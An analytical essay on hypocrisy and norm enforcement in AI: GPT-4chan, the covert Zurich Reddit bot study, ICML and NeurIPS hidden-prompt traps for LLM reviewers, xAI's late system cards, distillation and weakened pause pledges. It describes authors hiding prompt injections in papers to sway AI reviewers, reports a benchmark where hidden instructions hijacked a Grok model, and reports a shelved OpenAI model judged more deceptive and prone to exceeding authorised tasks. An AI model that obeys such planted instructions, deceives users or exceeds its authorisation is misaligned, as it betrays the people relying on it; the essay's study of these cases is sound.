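Kilcher started from GPT-J, a language model that anyone could download. He trained it further on a public dataset of more than 134 million posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous site 4chan, where many users post racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages. He then connected the model to bots that posted on the board as if they were people. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, reports that ten bots posted 30,000 times over two 24-hour periods and wrote about a tenth of everything on the board. Some users suspected that a government team was behind the posts. The accounts often posted empty messages, imitating people who had posted only a picture, and this finally revealed that they were bots.

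On 3 June Kilcher published a video about the experiment. According to The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, he also released the trained model, though not the code for the bots, on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. In the model card he strongly advised against deploying it in the real world without understanding its behaviour and setting strict limits. He had just deployed it himself with few limits, so any hypocrisy in this case was arguably his.

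Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, accepted that people could build and test a model like GPT-4chan. The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile* (2022) reports that she objected that anyone could download it, and that Kilcher had experimented on forum users, many of them teenagers, without their knowledge. Hugging Face's engineers quickly released a feature for restricting access, and the company disabled the model soon afterwards. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, when the restriction feature wasn't ready. But the chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that if Kilcher had asked about the 4chan posts, the company would probably have tried to discourage him.

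On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement condemning the deployment. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, counted 360 signatories by 5 July. The signatories acknowledged that the AI community lacked norms for developing and deploying such models responsibly, but said its members still had to condemn "clearly irresponsible practices". They also accepted that someone might have a good reason to train a model on toxic speech, for instance to detect it. They objected mainly that Kilcher had used the model to post tens of thousands of hateful messages without revealing that a bot had written them.

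### Objections to the signatories

Dustin Tran, a senior research scientist at Google Brain, opposed releasing GPT-4chan without restrictions, but he also opposed the letter. Analytics India Magazine quotes him as saying that condemning "a single independent researcher" in this way "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". He was objecting to the severity of the penalty, and his objection would hold even if the signatories had never violated a research norm. It would be a charge of double standards only if others had done the same thing without being condemned. The Gradient lists four earlier research projects in which academics used models to generate hate speech, but none of those teams released a model trained to do so. Those projects therefore don't show that the signatories were harder on an outsider than on their own colleagues.

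The signatories could also have been accused of something closer to hypocrisy. They included a managing director at Meta AI, OpenAI's head of policy research, and researchers at Google, DeepMind and Microsoft, all companies that build powerful models. Vee came closest to making this accusation when she asked whether the makers of the tools Kilcher had used "also merit censure". She listed OpenAI, Hugging Face and the researchers who had collected the 4chan posts among those who might share responsibility. One of those researchers, Antonis Papasavva, signed the letter while his team's dataset was still free to download. But nobody prominent seems to have called him or any other signatory a hypocrite.

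The signatories' best reply to the charge of hypocrisy is that they were condemning something much narrower than the release of a powerful model. Liang defended the letter on Twitter by writing that there were legitimate scientific reasons to train a model on toxic text, but that the deployment of GPT-4chan lacked them. Papasavva's team had published posts so that others could study 4chan, which is very different from disguising bots as people and flooding a forum with abuse. In the experiments by Alicke and colleagues, people were much more likely to see hypocrisy when the critic's fault closely resembled the one condemned. Most signatories who worked for companies also had little say over what their employers released.

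The reply is weaker for critics whose main complaint was that anyone could download the model. OpenAI withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear of misuse but later released it, so an OpenAI employee who made that complaint could expect to be challenged about GPT-2's release.

The signatories had partly admitted the charge that they were enforcing a norm nobody had agreed to. Only a month earlier, two Stanford institutes had publicly called on the field to develop norms for releasing such models. Vee asked whether an "AI community" existed and, if so, who should control its guidelines. She pointed out that a few hundred credentialed researchers were addressing thousands or perhaps millions of enthusiasts. The signatories could answer that the norm against experimenting on people without their consent is much older than language models. But Kilcher insisted to The Verge that he was just a YouTuber,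 which implied that university ethics rules didn't apply to him. The two sides disagreed more about whom the norm covered than about whether it existed.

Kilcher defended himself by asking his critics for one concrete instance of harm and arguing that people could do the same damage with existing models. He didn't cite his critics' own conduct. The case is therefore weak evidence about perceived hypocrisy, and better evidence of how condemnation can affect someone who has no obligations to the critics.

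### After the letter

Some of the changes that people might credit to the statement happened before Liang and Reich circulated it. Hugging Face had already disabled the model, and Kilcher had expressed some regret. He told The Verge that he would mostly criticise "the decision to start the project at all" and that he planned to work on things with a better outcome for the community. He had also tweeted that AI ethics people were just angry because he had pranked them. In 2023 he and a large group of volunteers released Open Assistant, a free chatbot. That fits his plan, but he had described the plan before the statement circulated, so the statement probably deserves little of the credit.

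The controversy may even have helped Kilcher. By mid-June the video had about 143,000 views, making it the fifth most watched on his channel, although he earned no advertising money from it. Commenters on Reddit's machine-learning forum and the technology site Hacker News mostly liked the project, while those on Hugging Face mostly criticised it. Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned. In the earlier model of compliance, abuse like this could lower *p*, the chance that anyone condemns the next release, even if nobody thinks the critics are hypocrites.

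Hugging Face couldn't recall the copies that people had already made. A more lasting result was probably the feature for restricting access that its engineers built under pressure from critics. Other developers could then use that feature.

Later releases give little sign that hobbyists adopted a norm of limiting access. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt found almost 35,000 downloadable models for generating images of particular real people, most of them on the site Civitai. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96 percent of them depicted women. The models violated the hosting sites' terms of service. Many uploaders may never have heard of the GPT-4chan affair, and without it there might have been even more of these models.

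*Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), a study by David Gray Widder and colleagues, helps explain why outside criticism has so little effect on hobbyists. The researchers interviewed contributors to an open-source project for making deepfakes, which are fake images or videos of real people. The contributors based their idea of their responsibilities largely on "Freedom 0", the free-software principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. They also tended to believe that technology is neutral and that its spread is inevitable. Widder and colleagues concluded that openness exposes flaws in the code to close scrutiny but does much less to prevent people from misusing code that works well.

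Kilcher's argument that others could do the same damage anyway is a version of the belief in inevitability. A developer who holds this belief feels little obligation to limit access to a model, so *m* is already low. Learning that a critic is a hypocrite can't lower it much further. The interviews covered people who had chosen to work on deepfake software, so other hobbyists may be more receptive.

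### The Zurich experiment

In April 2025, academics had to respond to a similar experiment by other academics. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, revealed that researchers linked to the University of Zurich had secretly used AI to write comments there. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the bots posted 1,783 comments over about four months.

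Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but thought the subject was important enough to justify it. Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’* adds that the ethics board had approved arguments based on values. The researchers then personalised replies by guessing users' age, race, gender, politics and location, without seeking approval for the change.

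Other academics condemned the Zurich researchers at least as harshly as they had condemned Kilcher. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Amy Bruckman of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who had signed the letter about GPT-4chan, called it the worst violation of internet research ethics she had seen, "no contest", in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. If she had been applying the norm more strictly to outsiders, she could easily have shown it here by judging fellow academics less harshly.

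Liang and Reich, however, named Kilcher, whereas the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network of people who study technology companies, didn't name any of the researchers when it called the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025). The team had kept its members' identities secret. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* attributes this to fear of reprisals. The contrast is poor evidence of a double standard, because the critics couldn't name people whose identities they didn't know, though Kilcher's supporters could still reasonably resent it.

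| | GPT-4chan | Zurich experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed posts | About 30,000 in two days | 1,783 in about four months |
| Public target | Kilcher by name | An anonymous team |
| Action by platforms | Hugging Face disabled the model | Reddit banned the accounts and made legal demands |
| Action by a university | None | A formal warning to the principal investigator |
| Offenders' response | Partial regret about starting the project | An apology and a decision not to publish |

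The university was more lenient than the researchers' peers. Its ethics commission told the moderators who complained that it had issued a formal warning, but that it had no power to block publication and that doing so would be disproportionate, since the risks were minimal and the insights important. Officials later said the ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to follow Reddit's rules and inform participants as much as possible. They also said the university wasn't responsible for the study because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before it began. If the warning went to that researcher, it may have had few consequences for them.

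Academics did make accusations of hypocrisy, but against companies. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research complained that companies cite unethical studies as a reason to restrict independent research "despite experimenting on their users themselves". It also thought companies were probably running many more unethical AI experiments, with less oversight than scientists have. Facebook, for example, had covertly altered thousands of users' news feeds to study their moods, and drew wide criticism for it in 2014. The coalition members demanded that companies, scientists and "some random person with a large language model" all disclose their experiments on the public, and didn't use the companies' conduct to excuse the Zurich team.

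The forum's moderators also explained why they hadn't condemned OpenAI, which had used the forum's posts to test how persuasive its models were, in the same way as the Zurich team. They said OpenAI had worked with downloaded posts and hadn't experimented on anyone without consent. They drew this distinction in their first announcement, before the Zurich team or its defenders could make the obvious charge of double standards.

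The researchers at first defended their decision to break the forum's rules. They later apologised, took their preliminary findings offline and, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, decided not to publish. Academics need publications more than YouTubers do, so it would make sense for criticism from peers to affect them more. But Reddit's lawyers were threatening the researchers at the same time, and the record doesn't show how much each pressure contributed to their retreat.

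The Zurich ethics committee said it would adopt stricter reviews and coordinate with online communities before such experiments, but nobody appears to have measured whether researchers now run fewer covert experiments. At least one later study, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), used a different design, assigning 3,160 people to different chatbot conditions. In one condition, a chatbot argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing its purpose. These users were still deceived about the chatbot's aim, but they probably did not believe it was a rape victim. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, whereas one openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36.

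### Conferences that set traps

The organisers of machine-learning conferences have more power over academics than any open letter does, because they decide which papers to accept. Some authors had begun adding instructions to their papers, invisible to human readers, that told a language model to write a favourable review. In July 2025 the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) declared this to be misconduct in *Publication Ethics*.

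The authors could object that the trick works only on reviewers who use language models, which ICML had forbidden. The organisers compared the trick to bribery, since an author who offers a reviewer a bribe does wrong even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take one. They found a handful of cases among the accepted papers but didn't reject them, because the conference was about a week away, authors had probably booked their travel, and rejection seemed too severe to the organisers. Instead, they contacted the authors and reported them to ICML's board. They also said that hidden instructions were acceptable if they were meant to detect reviewers who used language models.

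The next year they used such instructions themselves. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes ICML's two policies for reviewers. Policy A banned language models entirely, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper or polish a review. No reviewer who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A.

To catch violations, the organisers built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the paper's file telling a language model to include both phrases in its review. The chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion, so a human reviewer would be extremely unlikely to use both phrases by chance. A person also checked every flagged review. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the chance of even one false accusation across all Policy A reviews at 0.0001.

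They caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 offending reviews. Of these, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered, and the organisers rejected 497 papers connected with them, about 2 percent of all submissions. Co-authors who had done nothing wrong presumably lost their papers too. The penalty was much harsher than the one for the authors who had tried to rig their reviews in 2025. But these reviewers had explicitly agreed to the ban, and ICML had warned that reviewers who failed in their duties could lose all their papers. Kilcher had made no such promise and received no such warning.

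NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, set the same kind of trap in 2026. Some reviewers objected, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, complained that the trap "presumes bad faith" and treats reviewers as suspects. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey called it a poor mechanism that would not solve the bigger problems of peer review. Neither accused the organisers of doing what they forbade, and ICML does not seem to have faced that accusation either.

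ICML had condemned the use of hidden text to obtain a good review, but its own hidden text had a different purpose, which it had declared acceptable a year earlier. A charge of hypocrisy would therefore have been only superficially plausible, on the grounds that organisers and dishonest authors were hiding the same kind of text in the same kind of file. The resemblance still misled Auer, who noticed hidden text in the first paper he reviewed for NeurIPS, assumed that its authors had put it there, and recommended rejection. He withdrew the complaint after finding similar text in a second paper. The NeurIPS organisers told reviewers who wrote to them not to penalise the authors, but a reviewer who didn't ask might have rejected an innocent author's paper.

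Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, told The Transmitter that researchers had expressed "overwhelming support" for the trap because they were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI-generated text. Shah helped design the method and may have heard more from its supporters than its critics. His remark also doesn't show whether reviewers became more honest, only that researchers approved of the enforcement.

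### How many people followed the rules

The 795 reviews were about 1 percent of all ICML reviews, but that total includes reviews under Policy B. If half of all reviews came under Policy A (an invented figure), the trap caught about 2 percent of those. The true violation rate must have been higher. Although most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 percent of the time in tests, news of the trap was public for almost the whole review period, and a reviewer could defeat it by rewriting the model's text. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the trap may catch only the most careless offenders.

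NeurIPS organisers used a different method on position papers, which argue for a view, and found a much higher rate of apparent violations. Authors had to write these papers themselves and could use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. According to NeurIPS (2026), the organisers checked submissions with Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. They rejected 178 of the 969 papers, with no normal right of appeal, and required another 123 groups of authors to supply evidence, such as earlier drafts, that they had followed the rule.

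All the authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. Pangram flagged at least half the text in each of 22 rejected papers whose authors said they had used no AI or didn't answer. Some of the 178 may have been innocent. The organisers cite audits that put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1 percent, but they tested the distinction between permitted editing and forbidden writing on only ten passages. Using an AI program to find AI writing wasn't hypocritical, because the rule restricted only how authors wrote their papers.

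The NeurIPS figures also show that the temptation was growing quickly. Among position papers, the share in which Pangram flagged every section rose from 8.2 percent in 2025 to 28.2 percent in 2026. In a separate track for datasets and evaluations, the share with at least 90 percent of the text flagged rose from 0.8 to 9.3 percent. Rules also differ between conferences, so authors can more easily see any one rule as arbitrary. ICLR, a third leading conference, let authors and reviewers use language models in 2026 as long as they disclosed it.

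Many researchers broke rules they had recently promised to follow, even though nobody had exposed the organisers as cheats. Saving a few days' work was probably enough of a reason. To test whether an organiser's misconduct makes reviewers less honest, researchers would have to separate its effect from a violation rate that is already high and rising. ICML could compare the number of reviewers it catches next year with the 506 it caught in 2026, but a fall might mean only that reviewers had learned to search files for hidden text.

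## Condemnations between AI companies

ICML could reject 497 papers to punish dishonest reviewers, but no AI company can punish another this way. A company's employees can criticise a rival in public and hope that the rival's customers, staff or regulators respond. Those groups know that the critic's employer would gain from their response, and they can often find a similar fault in the employer's own record.

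### Grok 4's missing report

About a week after xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, joined Boaz Barak of OpenAI in criticising xAI for publishing no system card. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*, quotes Marks as calling the launch "reckless" and a break with the practices of other major laboratories. Barak also wrote that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training.

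xAI couldn't easily claim that the norm didn't apply to it. In May 2024 it had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, which included a promise to be open about risk assessments, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. Musk had also been calling AI an existential threat since 2014. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said it was "false" that the company hadn't tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI didn't answer when Nolan asked whether a card existed.

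The obvious countercharge was that other major laboratories had broken the norm too. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025. OpenAI responded that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence. Google couldn't use that defence for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, Google released the model free to the public on 25 March 2025 and justified the missing model card on 3 April by calling the release "experimental". Yet Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google was promoting it as its most capable model yet and still hadn't published a card.

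Google eventually published a six-page card. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the information "meager". A Google spokesperson told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest the company had gone back on its commitments, and promised a fuller report later. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers accused Google that August of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google could reply that its promise to report publicly set no deadline, though a safety report is much less useful once millions of people are using the model.

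xAI doesn't seem to have made the countercharge itself. Hendrycks disputed the facts, and it was journalists who brought up the rivals' records. Marks also brought them up, conceding that Google and OpenAI "have issues". He argued that they at least tested their models before release and wrote down what they found. If he was right, xAI's fault was more serious than theirs, but only xAI knew what it had tested.

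### What xAI published afterwards

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August 2025, exactly six weeks after the launch. By then xAI had a card for Grok 4, while OpenAI still had none for GPT-4.1.

The delay mattered because for six weeks the public knew neither how capable the model was nor how xAI was guarding against misuse. According to the card, the web version of Grok 4 scored 71 percent on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with 22 percent for human experts. xAI wrote that it had installed filters to block help with biological weapons. The company didn't date its tests, so the card doesn't settle whether Marks was right to say that there had been none before release. A month later, xAI stated in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that it had tested that model before releasing it.

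xAI, which now also calls itself SpaceXAI, has published cards for most of its main models since then, though not always on time.

| Model | Launch | Date on the card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.20 | By 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Unclear |
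| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | No card linked in the announcement | Unclear |

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) states that the model was already available to the public but does not give its release date. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) has a short section on safety and no link to a system card, though SpaceXAI may have published one elsewhere. The next model, Grok 4.8, was still in training on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026), so no card was due yet.

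A model card published on time can still contain little about safety. For Grok 4.20, xAI let outside evaluators test an early version and published some unflattering results. On one benchmark, hidden instructions hijacked the model in 33 percent of attempts, compared with 2 percent for Grok 4, though the test settings may have differed. But SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes its "primary purpose" as detailing what the model can do, and puts coding and office work ahead of the safety tests. SpaceXAI corrected the results of four tests in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after publishing it, including those on honesty and self-harm, and listed the corrections at the front.

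Publishing cards also didn't mean that xAI was keeping its other promises. The Information reported in autumn 2025 that xAI had violated its new safety policy almost immediately by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, had spotted the breach and accused xAI of "trying to do so quietly". In January 2026 California's attorney general began investigating claims that people had used Grok to make thousands of sexualised images of women and children without their consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026).

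### Law, customers and the press

Nolan found that xAI had published no safety tests for earlier versions of Grok either. The change after July 2025 therefore fits the idea that Barak and Marks shamed the company into complying, but other pressures on it were growing at the same time.

European law is the most plausible alternative. On 31 July 2025 xAI said it would sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI, but criticized other parts of the code as harmful to innovation, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies more certainty about how to meet their legal duties. The European Commission describes this chapter as relevant only to the few companies that make the most advanced models. Those companies' duties under the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August. xAI published the card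 less than three weeks later and specifically mentioned EU customers in it.

California's SB 53 can't explain the first card, because the governor signed it only on 29 September 2025, but it could explain some later ones. According to the text reproduced by AGORA (2025), a database of AI policies, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A system card can serve as the report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. The law took effect in January 2026, yet the Grok 4.5 card came six days late. If that model was above the computing threshold, SpaceXAI had to publish the required information elsewhere by launch day.

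Customers had a use for the card too. Microsoft, which sells access to Grok 4 through its cloud service, warned buyers that in its own tests the model was "less aligned" than others it offered directly, and referred them to xAI's card. Publishing the card could also end journalists' questions about it.

xAI probably hadn't come to value openness for its own sake. In March 2026 it lost a first attempt to stop California from enforcing a different law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. In the earlier model of compliance, the expected penalty for publishing nothing had probably risen more than the company's felt obligation, *m*.

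The law and the criticism partly overlap as explanations. In SB 53, California's legislators wrote that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them reported consistently enough. A press release from the California State Senate described the bill as turning voluntary commitments into "a level playing field". Condemning a company that lags behind can help persuade legislators that a norm needs legal force, even if the company ignores the criticism.

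It is unclear what persuaded xAI to publish the Grok 4 card, but its critics' flaws didn't stop it. One reason may be that nobody had to trust Barak or Marks. Customers could check for themselves that the card was missing, whatever OpenAI's own record. It is harder to tell whether critics with better records would have got the card published sooner. Google's critics included campaigners, lawmakers and a think tank, none of whom had models of their own to document, and Google still took more than two weeks to publish a six-page card. But Google had published cards before and may have planned to publish this one anyway.

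### The accusation that Chinese companies copied Claude

Outsiders had much more trouble checking an accusation that Anthropic made in February 2026. Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from its model Claude. The technique, known as distillation, trains one model on a stronger model's answers to a huge number of questions. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. Anthropic objected to rivals distilling Claude in violation of its terms of use.

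Critics replied that AI companies, including Anthropic, had trained their models on other people's writing without permission. The two acts are alike in important ways, since in both a company collects a great deal of material that someone else paid to produce, uses it to build a commercial product, and doesn't ask permission because it might be refused.

Anthropic's best answer is that its accusation concerned fraudulent accounts, whereas reading a public web page doesn't require a false identity. But Anthropic hadn't obtained all its training material from public web pages either. In a lawsuit brought by authors, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books could be lawful, but that downloading millions of pirated copies to build a library was a different matter. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, five months before it complained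 about how other companies had obtained its work.

A second difference is that a model trained on Claude's answers can replace Claude for many customers, while a model that has learned from a novel is seldom a substitute for the novel. This makes distillation look worse to Anthropic, but it also gives Anthropic more to gain from condemning it, and people discount punishment from someone who profits. Distillation also raises a safety concern, because a copy can pick up Claude's abilities without the restrictions Anthropic built around them. That concern doesn't depend on who owns the answers, so Anthropic's treatment of authors has no bearing on it.

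Whether Anthropic was a hypocrite therefore depends on the norm it was enforcing. If the norm was "don't train on other people's work without permission", the charge is fair. If it was "don't use fake accounts to get around a supplier's rules", the critics were pointing to a related fault. The students questioned by Alicke and colleagues were much less likely to see hypocrisy in such cases. Many people would probably hear the first norm even if Anthropic meant the second. The settlement was also recent and involved conduct similar to what Anthropic condemned. In Chow and Levin's experiments, a countercharge was more damaging under those conditions.

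This damage could matter more than it did with Grok 4, because the public had to rely on Anthropic's own investigation for the number of accounts and who was behind them. Someone who doubts Anthropic's honesty about its own data can reasonably question its evidence. But greater credibility might not have changed much. The accused companies answer to Chinese customers and officials, who have little reason to punish them for learning from an American competitor, so *S* in the model was small from the start.

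Nobody has published figures showing whether the copying fell. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was still calling for tighter controls on distillation on 27 July 2026, so he evidently didn't think five months of bad publicity had solved the problem. To measure an effect, Anthropic would have to report how many accounts used for copying it found each month and how hard it looked for them. Even a fall might mean only that Anthropic had become better at blocking accounts or that the copiers had become better at hiding.

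### Weaker safety frameworks

Anthropic also loosened one of its own rules that February. Since 2023, its safety framework had committed it to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards to handle. The new version weakened the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic to make commitments alone while competitors pressed ahead.

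A company that openly relaxes its own rule isn't a hypocrite, but it may still have let down people who relied on the old promise. An employee who joined Anthropic or a customer who chose Claude because of the pledge to pause has good reason to complain. The company may also get little credit for its candour, since people can judge an openly relaxed standard more harshly than hypocrisy, as they did in *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*.

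In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their systems became too dangerous. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

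Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, relying mostly on public documents. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh. It received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. The overall grades are a poor measure of compliance with any one norm, since Anthropic could abandon a central promise and still rank first, and xAI could start publishing system cards and still fall. xAI was among the four companies that didn't answer the institute's questionnaire, which may have lowered its score.

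The index is open to the charge of bias, since the institute behind it has long called for drastic action on AI and several of the reviewers share its fears. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that let anyone download their models, because those companies leave many safety controls to the customer. These objections weaken the letter grades more than the finding about pauses, which readers can check by comparing the old and new versions of a company's framework. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies. He said that more than half of them took part this time, whereas at first almost none were interested. Taking part, however, does not show that a company keeps its promises.

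OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of a company sticking to a standard when it was expensive. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

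OpenAI gave up a product that it had already paid to train, while its competitors pressed ahead. The loss was limited, though, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold back, since few businesses want an assistant that lies to them and exceeds its instructions. And it acted in the month when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew public attention to the risks of AI. The episode shows that a company can enforce its own standard after weakening its pledge to pause, but not how much the standard influenced the decision.

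### Did one retreat cause another?

A single broken promise could do far more damage than it causes directly if other companies copy it, and some of the companies' own statements suggest that they would. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Kaplan gave competitors' behaviour as a reason for Anthropic's change ten months later.

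These statements show that companies watch each other and find each other's conduct a convenient reason to relax their own commitments, but not that Anthropic would have kept its pledge if OpenAI had kept a stricter one. All four companies faced the same investors, the same demand for better models and the same lack of a binding law. If those pressures grew in 2025 and 2026, the companies might have weakened their frameworks at about the same time even without watching each other.

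The order of the changes would be more informative than their total number. Researchers could date every revision of every framework and check whether companies relaxed a rule soon after a close competitor relaxed the same one, while leaving their other rules alone. Minutes of the meetings where managers approved the changes would be even better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them. Until somebody does this work, the claim that retreats spread from one company to another remains plausible but unproven.

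Even a proven chain of retreats need not involve hypocrisy. In the model, a rival's retreat lowers *n*, the share of peers who comply. It can also raise *c*, because a company that pauses loses more when a competitor is likely to use the time to get ahead. Both effects would occur even if the rival had never lectured anybody. Hypocrisy has an additional effect only if managers react more strongly to a retreat by a company that used to preach restraint. They may well do so, because when the company that talked most about safety gives up a promise, others can conclude that nobody will keep it.

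### Calling for a pause while building

People who build powerful AI can seem hypocritical when they say that everyone should slow down. In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Nevada company records later showed that he had incorporated xAI about two weeks before the letter appeared. He announced the company in July, before the six months were over.

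Musk replied at the launch that he would have preferred a pause but didn't think it was realistic. The letter hadn't asked anyone to pause alone, and xAI's first model, released that November, was weaker than GPT-4, so he may not have broken the letter's terms. A more convincing complaint is that he hid an interest, since people reading the letter in March couldn't have known that one of its most famous signatories was about to compete with the companies he was asking to pause. No leading company announced a pause, but Musk's inconsistency probably explains little of that. OpenAI had a popular product to improve and would have been just as reluctant if he had never signed.

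Someone can sincerely want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone. This is a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do, and the result can be bad for all of them. Suppose there are two AI companies, and each outcome has a value for one of them. The values here are invented.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 4 | 0 |
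| Company continues | 3 | 1 |

Both companies do best if both pause. But a company that pauses alone gets nothing, so it has to guess what the other will do. Let *q* be the chance that the rival pauses. Pausing is then worth 4*q* on average, and continuing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Pausing is the better choice only if

4*q* > 1 + 2*q*,

which means that *q* must be above one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each company needs to be assured of the other.

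Perceived hypocrisy can do harm in this game. If a company thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its rival means what it says about pausing, it should pause. If it then learns that the rival is secretly planning a bigger model and lowers its estimate to 40 percent, it should continue. Both companies then get a payoff of 1 instead of 4, even though neither has changed its mind about the danger.

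Now suppose that getting ahead of a rival that has paused is worth 5 instead of 3. Continuing is then worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, which is more than the 4*q* from pausing, however likely the rival is to pause. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each company continues even if it is certain that the other is sincere, so neither exposing a hypocrite nor having a spotless reputation makes a difference. A penalty of more than 1 for continuing would make pausing the better choice. Nobody knows which game the AI companies are playing, and the companies may disagree about it. Kaplan's explanation of Anthropic's new framework would make sense in either game.

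The difference between hypocrisy and a collective action problem suggests a way to judge people who call for restraint while they keep building. They should support rules that would bind them as well as their competitors, and they should already be doing whatever they can safely do alone. Publishing a system card on launch day reveals no secrets to competitors and uses no computing power needed to train the next model, so competition doesn't excuse a company for failing to publish one, though it might excuse the company for not pausing.

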